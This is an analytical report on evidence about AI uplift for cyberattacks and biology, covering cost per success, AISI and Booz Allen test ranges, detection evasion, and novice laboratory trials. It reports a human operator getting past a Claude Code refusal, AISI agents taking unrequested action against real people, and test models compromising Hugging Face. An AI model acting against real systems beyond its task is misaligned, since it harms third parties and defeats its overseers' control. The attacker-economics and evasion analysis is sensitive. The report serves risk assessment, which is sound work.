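According to AISI, a full 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these four models has a recorded success on the whole attack, so these prices don't yet show what a successful attack would cost.

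Mythos Preview did finish, and Bowley's blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* estimated the cost at about $880 per run. The estimate rests on the price of its tokens, which cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6, and on a guess that it also used more of them. With three successes in ten runs, that comes to between $2,900 and $3,500 per success. A human expert taking 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625, so Bowley concluded that the human was better value.

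The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. AISI gave both models the same 100-million-token limit, so five times $85, or about $425, seems a more natural guess for the cost of a run. A different mix of input and output tokens could change that figure. The table below uses $425 a run and AISI's newer figure of 20 human hours, and one row uses the later version's six successes in ten.

| Assumptions | AI cost per success | Human cost |
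|---|---|---|
| Bowley's figures | $2,900–3,500 | $1,750–2,625 |
| $425 a run, 3 successes in 10, 20 human hours | $1,400 | $2,500–3,800 |
| $425 a run, 6 successes in 10, 20 human hours | $710 | $2,500–3,800 |
| $425 a run, 1 success in 15, 20 human hours | $6,400 | $2,500–3,800 |

The last row uses the lowest success rate compatible with three successes in ten runs. Ten runs are therefore too few to tell which was cheaper, even when the price of a run is fixed.

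The AI is cheaper per success when its success rate exceeds the cost of a run divided by the expert's total pay. If a run costs $425 and the expert works 20 hours at $125 an hour, the break-even rate is 17%. It rises to 53% if the expert earns $40 an hour. At $20 an hour, the expert costs $400, so the AI is more expensive even if it never fails. Halving the token price halves each of these rates. These figures assume the expert succeeds at the first attempt; an expert who fails half the time costs twice as much per success.

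On shorter tasks, a model can cost far less than an expert. AISI compared costs on tasks that two models both solved every time, so the cost per run was also the cost per success. Opus 4.6 averaged $15.17 per task, which would pay for about seven minutes of an expert's time at $125 an hour. According to AISI's results as quoted by Slashdot, GPT-5.5 solved one hard reverse-engineering task for $1.73. Digital Today reports that an expert could need about 12 hours for the same task, which would cost about $1,500 at that hourly rate. Even if only one run in a hundred had worked, at the same price per run, a success would have cost $173.

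AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. On that evidence, token costs grow no faster than wages as tasks lengthen, and the model loses its cost advantage mainly because it fails more often.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, is less optimistic about the newest models. Working from METR's data on software tasks in December 2025, Ord estimated that human engineers cost $120 an hour and AI agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical. But OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate. Ord cautions that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true costs may be several times lower.

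### How quickly the price falls

Ord asked what the best performance costs when it first appears. For misuse by large numbers of people, the cost of the same performance a year or two later matters more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord on this point, and estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On one mathematics benchmark, the cost of a given score fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. At Epoch AI's rates, a success that costs $965 today would cost about $100 to $190 in a year.

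Token prices alone have fallen more slowly. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, with no clear decline for flagship models. Most of Epoch AI's faster decline must therefore come from smaller models catching up with larger ones and from models needing fewer tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so real attacks may not get cheaper as fast as attacks in tests.

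### What the bill leaves out

Almost all these figures count only what the user pays for the model. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure ability, recommends counting every cost, and the other costs can be much larger. The table starts with the $10 run and adds an hour of skilled supervision at $125, then a 1% chance that a failed run is detected and costs the attacker $10,000. Both additions are invented examples to show the arithmetic.

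| Cost per success | 30% success rate | 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $33 | $200 |
| Supervision | $417 | $2,500 |
| Detection | $233 | $1,900 |
| Total | $683 | $4,600 |

The model accounts for about 5% or less of the total cost in both columns. Making it free would save this attacker little, but removing the need for supervision would cut the cost by more than half.

How much access to a target adds to the cost of a success depends on whether the attacker can try again after failing. If access costs $50 and still works after a failed attempt, it adds $50 to each success. If every failure ends access, an attacker with a 5% success rate has to buy it an average of 20 times per success, which adds $1,000. On AISI's ranges the model starts with access, so this cost is zero.

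Infrastructure can also cost more than tokens. When METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the computing power for their experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes some of that to its own setup, and an intrusion needs far less hardware. Kassianik and colleagues leave servers, storage and human reviewers' time out of their totals.

The cost of a success also includes checking the results. Mythos Preview produced five reports of flaws in curl, and a reviewer had to examine all five to find the one real flaw. Checking costs most when only an expert can recognise a success.

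Some corrections may lower the cost estimate. Irregular points out that an attacker with good tools may pay less per run than the evaluators did, while a novice who can't rebuild the evaluators' scaffold will pay more.

### Many targets at once

Cheap runs matter most to an attacker who doesn't care which targets they compromise. With $10,000, such an attacker could make one $10 run against each of 1,000 targets. A success rate of 5% would yield about 50 successes, and even 0.5% would yield about five. A human expert who spent 20 hours on each target would need roughly ten working years, while copies of a model can work in parallel. The wage comparison understates the change for this attacker, who could not have afforded enough experts to make the attempt.

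These totals hold only if the success rate against the targets is the same as in the test. They also assume that the attacker can tolerate failed attempts, and Irregular limits its argument to such cases. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an exploit only once, in which case its chance of success matters far more than its price.

The number of possible targets also affects how much an attacker should spend on each run. An attacker with a thousand targets can stop each run early, near the lowest cost per success, and move on to the next target, but one who needs a particular target has to keep paying as the cost per success rises. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure both ends of the curve, using large budgets to show what well-funded groups could achieve and small budgets to show what everyone else could.

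## What separates success on a test network from attacks on real ones?

When Mythos Preview took over the test network "The Last Ones", nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. According to the AI Security Institute, the network also lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. On a real network, an attacker who sets off a single alert can lose their access and all the work that went into getting it. The model had no reason to avoid detection in the test, so its success rate doesn't show how well it would do if it had to.

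The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) identified poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of capture-the-flag tasks, and described building ranges with defensive tools instead. But the ranges AISI used to compare open-weight models in 2026 still lacked these tools. After Mythos Preview's success, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, real-time response to intrusions, and software that watches individual machines for signs of attack.

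### Networks with defences

Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in every completed run, partly closes the gap between test networks and real ones. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The five-hour figure in the headlines comes from its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

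The range had automated security controls but no security team, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

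Some other differences from a real company made the test easier for the models, and others made it harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so it offers fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models had no internet access. AISI followed good security practice when building the network, so many real companies are probably easier to break into.

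Running times matter more when defenders are watching the network. The older model's median of 42.6 hours would give an alert security team nearly two days to notice something. The newer model's median of 15.4 hours would cut that time by almost two-thirds.

AISI's ranges also become outdated quickly, and one that is hard enough when design begins may be too easy by the time it is finished. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that by February 2026 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Later models exceeded that pace.

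In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models against a defended corporate network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Each model worked alone, issuing one command at a time, with no supporting software. Booz Allen scored what the network's logs and intrusion sensors recorded and ignored the models' own claims. Given a stolen employee login, Claude Mythos took control of the network on every attempt. It was also the only model to succeed without a login. It scored 80, and the runner-up, Grok-4.5, scored 49.

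Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in the ranking with a score of 13. Booz Allen then connected it to an attack harness (software that supplies hacking tools and keeps the model on task), and it performed about as well as Mythos. So the ranking measures what models do without this kind of help, which a competent attacker would give them. Booz Allen hasn't tested the Chinese or open-weight models with such harnesses.

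The Next Web mentions sensors on Booz Allen's network but no team that responded to them. The only figure for an active response comes from Booz Allen's own testing, in which coordinated countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%. Nobody has independently verified that figure, which the firm published alongside a product that disrupts AI attacks.

Even if the figure is right, its implications for attacks at scale depend on what happens after an attack is detected. If a model's success rate fell from 100% to 5%, each success would cost about $3,400 at $168 a run, which many criminals could afford. If one failure in a hundred ended the attacker's campaign, an attacker who kept trying would have an 84% chance of eventually succeeding. If half of failures ended it, the chance would be about 10%. Blocking an attack therefore protects companies other than the target only if the attacker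 also loses something.

### Real software, and the problem of staying hidden

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table adds results from Irregular's other test suites, which use constructed scenarios and narrower tasks.

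| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are a rough guide at best. Still, neither model solved any elite challenges, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra did break into the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to get through.

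Evasion is the skill an attacker would need on a monitored network, and it hardly changed, so the large gains elsewhere in the table could overstate the gain against a company with a good security team. A 52% evasion rate is still dangerous, since an attacker with many targets can accept being caught at about half of them.

Irregular's findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's own rating of the model. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the threshold.

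The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range. Zero Energy is hardened compared with "The Last Ones", while Irregular's toughest targets are harder still. A model can also qualify as "Critical" by the second route without being able to do what the first requires. A reader who sees only the word "Critical" therefore cannot tell which real organisations are now at risk.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

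An attacker who breaks in through a software flaw has to find the flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI treated these as separate skills in its June 2026 review of Mythos Preview. It found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, which it measured by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead on the same index, with a 90% interval of one to five months. The two models' intervals overlap, so the gap between them could be small.

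Many of these benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw at the start. One of them, ExploitGym, also switches off standard security protections, though a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, leaves them on. Both contributed a lot to the seven-month lead, so part of that lead comes from tests that remove obstacles a real attacker would face.

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, because models already scored near the maximum on some existing tests and the others measured something else. It relied instead on the jump in serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, but the extra spending on searches could also explain that jump. If the organisations had searched 3.6 times as much as in 2025 and found flaws at the old rate, they would have reached May's total without any improvement in the model.

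Users' reports are mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

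The curl maintainers had run several AI scanners over their code before Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in it. Their lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. Alternatively, curl may have so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found almost nothing. Either way, an attacker free to choose a target would choose less thoroughly checked software.

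Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in this area was in telling real flaws from false ones. The curl maintainers remarked on how few false alarms it raised, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, agreed. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Having fewer false alarms to check saves defenders expert time and would save attackers just as much.

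Planted flaws make poor tests of discovery. In Booz Allen's study, nearly every model found the planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real one in a large software library. Booz Allen also reports that Mythos understood the real flaw well enough to exploit it, but doesn't explain how this is consistent with the zero scores. GPT-6 Astra, which Booz Allen didn't test, has since found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software during Irregular's tests.

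Models have also found real weaknesses for defenders. In a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its own research platform, AISI used several models to find and fix configuration errors, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that a larger government project, DROMOS, began as a planned four-week pilot, expanded into live government systems, and found hundreds of potential problems. The owners of these real networks did the searching and had no need to hide, whereas an intruder would have had to find the same weaknesses without being noticed.

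### Which step of an attack gets cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) present Google DeepMind's method for deciding how much a given skill matters. They argue that the main risk is AI greatly reducing the resources needed for demanding steps of an attack. They divide an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final goal, and look for the stages that have held attackers back.

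The method has four steps. The researchers first selected seven common types of attack, based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. They then identified each type's bottlenecks from detailed records of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each stage costs. Next, they chose tests aimed at those bottlenecks. Finally, they propose combining the results into a score for how far a model lowers attackers' costs. The score would account for time, success rate, the skill a user needs and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets.

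Speeding up one stage of an attack helps less once the other stages take up most of the time. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 100 hours: 20 to study the target, 50 to build an exploit and 30 to move through the network unnoticed. An AI model that cuts exploit development by 90% brings the total down to 55 hours. A second model that cuts the remaining development time by 90% saves only another 4.5 hours. The two improvements might look equally impressive on an exploit benchmark, but the second barely helps the attacker.

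If an intrusion needed one success at exploitation and one at evasion, and Irregular's rates for the two skills held in real attacks and were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 43% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Astra's exploitation rate is already perfect, so only better evasion could raise its figure. A real intrusion gives defenders more than one chance to notice, so the true limit could be lower.

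The bottleneck seems to have moved since 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, and it solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection or attribution, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra does better at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection or attribution. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests were different, but exploitation has clearly gone from a weak point to a strong one. Rodriguez and colleagues complained that evaluators paid too little attention to evasion and to keeping access, and this matters more now that other stages have become easy.

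Rodriguez and colleagues compare their basket of attacks to the one economists use to measure inflation, and it shares a known weakness of price indexes. When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and a basket based on last year's purchases misses the change. Attackers can also switch to a type of attack that AI has just made affordable, but it will be rare in records of past breaches if it used to be too expensive for criminals. The researchers expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket, but each update can only come after the attacks it records.

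### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work, from studying targets to extracting data. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible and calls the campaign one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. The campaign shows that a model weaker than those available now could carry out most of a real operation a year ago. It is much weaker evidence about what ordinary criminals could do, because they lack the staff, targets and infrastructure that a state-backed group already has.

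CSIS considers another case more typical. Between 2025 and 2026, a single skilled operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies. The AI tools sped up the work and surveyed hundreds of servers. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator was using it live 40 minutes later. AI let the operator attack many more targets, but the operator still had to direct every stage of the intrusion. The scale of such attacks is therefore limited by the number of skilled attackers and the hours they can spend supervising.

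That fits CSIS's judgement that moderately skilled groups gain most. States mostly use AI to refine what they could already do, and novices often can't recognise the mistakes in AI-written code. Moderately skilled groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations, know enough to check a model's output but previously lacked the staff to work faster. A model that needs supervision could therefore let the same number of attackers hit more victims.

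CSIS also quotes the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by AI-using groups rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. That count would rise if existing groups took up AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Most of the attacks relied on familiar methods, so the figure is better evidence that attackers have adopted AI than that AI has caused more harm.

### When test models reached real systems

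CSIS called fully autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" after Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026. Events that summer made this look out of date, at least as a statement about what models can do. In the best-known case, OpenAI models under test compromised Hugging Face. Booz Allen regards this as the first time a model completed every stage of an attack outside a laboratory. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, so a model may be able to compromise a real company without being able to solve Zero Energy.

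Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Simple methods are more worrying at scale than brilliant ones because they work against the many organisations with ordinary weaknesses. But we can't calculate a success rate from these incidents without knowing in how many runs a model had a similar opportunity and did not use it.

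AISI had an incident of its own in August, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that their task did not call for. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, and had resumed most of its testing by October.

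The incident exposed a conflict between realism and safety. Internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but it also means the models could attack real systems. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy, so the models had to solve the range without a resource any real attacker would have. Evaluators may have to accept less realistic tests as models become more capable, which is when realistic tests would be most useful.

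### More patches, but no matching rise in attacks

If AI had made real attacks much easier for large numbers of people, the number of attacks should eventually rise. By September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable increase in attacks. In November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin said experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, though Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

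A record year for patches could leave software safer, because each flaw that defenders find and fix is one fewer for attackers to use. But only those who install the patches benefit, and publishing a patch reveals to everyone that the flaw exists. CSIS reports that attackers start looking for vulnerable systems within minutes of an announcement.

A company that receives 100 patches a month and takes 30 days to install each one has about 100 known flaws open at any moment. If AI triples the number of patches and the company works no faster, it will have about 300. To stay at 100, it would have to install each patch within ten days. When defenders find more flaws, slow organisations can therefore end up worse off, even if no attacker ever uses AI to find one.

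The bottleneck analysis suggests one reason attacks haven't risen in step. Even state-linked groups often get in through flaws that already have a patch, according to the NCSC. CSIS adds that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and that weaknesses in logins and identity checks played a significant part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. Attackers who can log in with a stolen password don't need a model seven months ahead at building exploits. Such a model matters most against well-defended targets, which are fewer but often more important. It may still help against ordinary targets after the break-in, as Mythos did when Booz Allen gave it a stolen login.

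The NCSC's statements differ on which side AI favours. Its annual report says defenders keep a structural advantage because they own the network, can monitor it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result. Both can be right, since Chismon was describing the present and the report says the defenders' advantage depends on investment and discipline. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also from the NCSC, predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without changing what they want.

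Restricted access may also be limiting the number of attacks. Public users face the safeguards that AISI had switched off, and OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security professionals. No company controls who uses downloadable models, but in 2025 AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. The gaps it measured in 2026 were narrower, though AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability. If the 6-to-10-month lag held for Zero Energy, downloadable models would solve it between about May and September 2027.

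## Does help with biology on paper become success in a laboratory?

A cyberattack takes place on computers, where a model can do the work itself. Work with a dangerous pathogen also requires equipment, materials and a person to do the physical work, so a model can know a great deal of biology and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Evaluators found that help from 2025 AI models led to large gains in answers to test questions and in written plans, but at most a modest gain in physical laboratory work.

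### Answers to questions

Models overtook specialists on some biology tests early in 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post from METR (2026). That score measures what the model knows, not whether an untrained person could get that knowledge from the model and use it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested untrained people on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants with no science background spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

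Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is the ratio of the two groups' odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), not of their accuracy.

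Experts had answered four of the task sets without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. On one virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them. Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

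AI made no detectable difference on one task set, where scores averaged 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone doing that set the main research paper on the subject, and they suggest that AI had less to add because nobody needed to search the literature. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. The novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When those using AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because they can waste weeks of work.

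### Written plans

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a sensitive laboratory procedure as non-experts with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scored the plans on a ten-point scale, on which anything below five lacked at least one essential component. It then checked the feasibility of selected plans in a laboratory.

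An odds ratio doesn't show how many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% of the AI group did. If 50% of the internet group did, the same ratio would mean about 82% of the AI group did.

CSIS points out that the result concerns writing a plan, not carrying it out. A large gain on paper could become a small one in a laboratory, because people who need AI to write a feasible plan may also be less able to follow it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the share of novices with a feasible plan from 20% to 54%, again multiplying the odds by 4.7. If one in ten people with a feasible plan could carry it out, overall success would rise from 2% to 5.4%. If the rate were only one in fifty for those who needed AI, and still one in ten for the rest, overall success would rise from 2% to just 2.7%.

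AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without published figures for a comparison group, these studies show that novices can succeed with AI, but not that AI caused their success. The participants who used the model more may also have been more motivated or more capable, which could explain their higher success rate.

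### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest evidence on physical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

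Each participant had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all. Participants worked alone on five tasks: a basic skills exercise, three core tasks that stood in for a longer workflow of concern to biosecurity experts, and a measurement task. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and their only training was in safety and a four-hour introduction to AI. They had to choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

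Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators, who took no part in the judging, collected samples from both groups and mixed them before assessment.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making success only a quarter as likely, or more than two and a half times as likely.

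The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was on a core task that depends on careful manual technique, which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group completed. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, a novice with a 20% chance of completing a task without AI would have about a 28% chance with it. In this analysis, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%, and an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

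The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. The steps follow one another, so a group that gets more people through the first step will tend to stay ahead at later ones, which makes this weaker evidence than a lead on 21 independent steps would be. When Hong and colleagues analysed progress through each task as a whole, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%. AI seems to have helped more novices get started and make further progress, without increasing the number who completed the whole workflow in the time available.

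Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence" that AI had no large effect. That is a fair summary, but far fewer people completed the workflow than the researchers had planned for, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The outcome surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

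| Median forecast of who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| People with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts of how many novices would succeed were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two figures imply that AI would make success only about 1.3 times as likely, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. The other forecasters expected AI to at least double the success rate.

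### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the gap between tests and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how a movement should feel or when a sample looks wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. In Active Site's trial, even the AI group found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people learn more from watching a task than from reading about it.

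A reanalysis from November 2026 found another cause. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked closely at one core task that required participants to make several choices before the hands-on work began. These choices required no practical skill.

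The original scoring counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials because their requests included them. Many had also requested other materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis instead scored each person on the materials they used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
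| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

If 56 people are counted, the 12 successes give a 21% success rate at the hands-on step. If only 29 are counted, the rate is 41%, although the numbers are small and the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 61%. Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 had made a choice that could not have worked.

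Poor advice from the models was part of the reason. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong recommendations on this task, the only one of the five on which the AI group did not have the higher success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation, because a person who follows wrong advice will fail however skilled they are. A newer model may give correct advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

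That figure is probably too high, however. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the people who chose wrongly would have done with the right choices. The 29 who chose well may have been more careful or better informed in general. Counting only the last attempt could also hide failures of technique, because someone who chose well, failed at the practical work and then switched to an unworkable approach would count as having chosen badly. Even at 41%, more than half of the people with workable choices failed, and this was only one of the three core tasks.

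Another result from the trial doesn't fit the tacit-knowledge explanation well. The researchers had expected the task that relied most on manual technique and visual judgement to be hard for people without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group completed it. AI's benefit was also clearest on this task.

Even if models gave better advice, users would still have to obtain it. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. On the one task for which Hong and colleagues checked, people who used AI more did not clearly do better. This appears to contradict AISI's internal studies, but the estimate was so imprecise that heavy use could have more than doubled the odds of success or lowered them somewhat.

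A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would show whether the corrected advice makes a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work when they published the reanalysis. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters who knew the 2025 result what a repeat would find. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But the forecasters didn't yet know how many failures had started with wrong choices, and they might give higher forecasts now.

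### How long does it take to learn the rest?

Even with perfect advice, somebody has to do the physical work. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. The table gives their estimates.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
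| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so the years it takes to become an expert offer little protection. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

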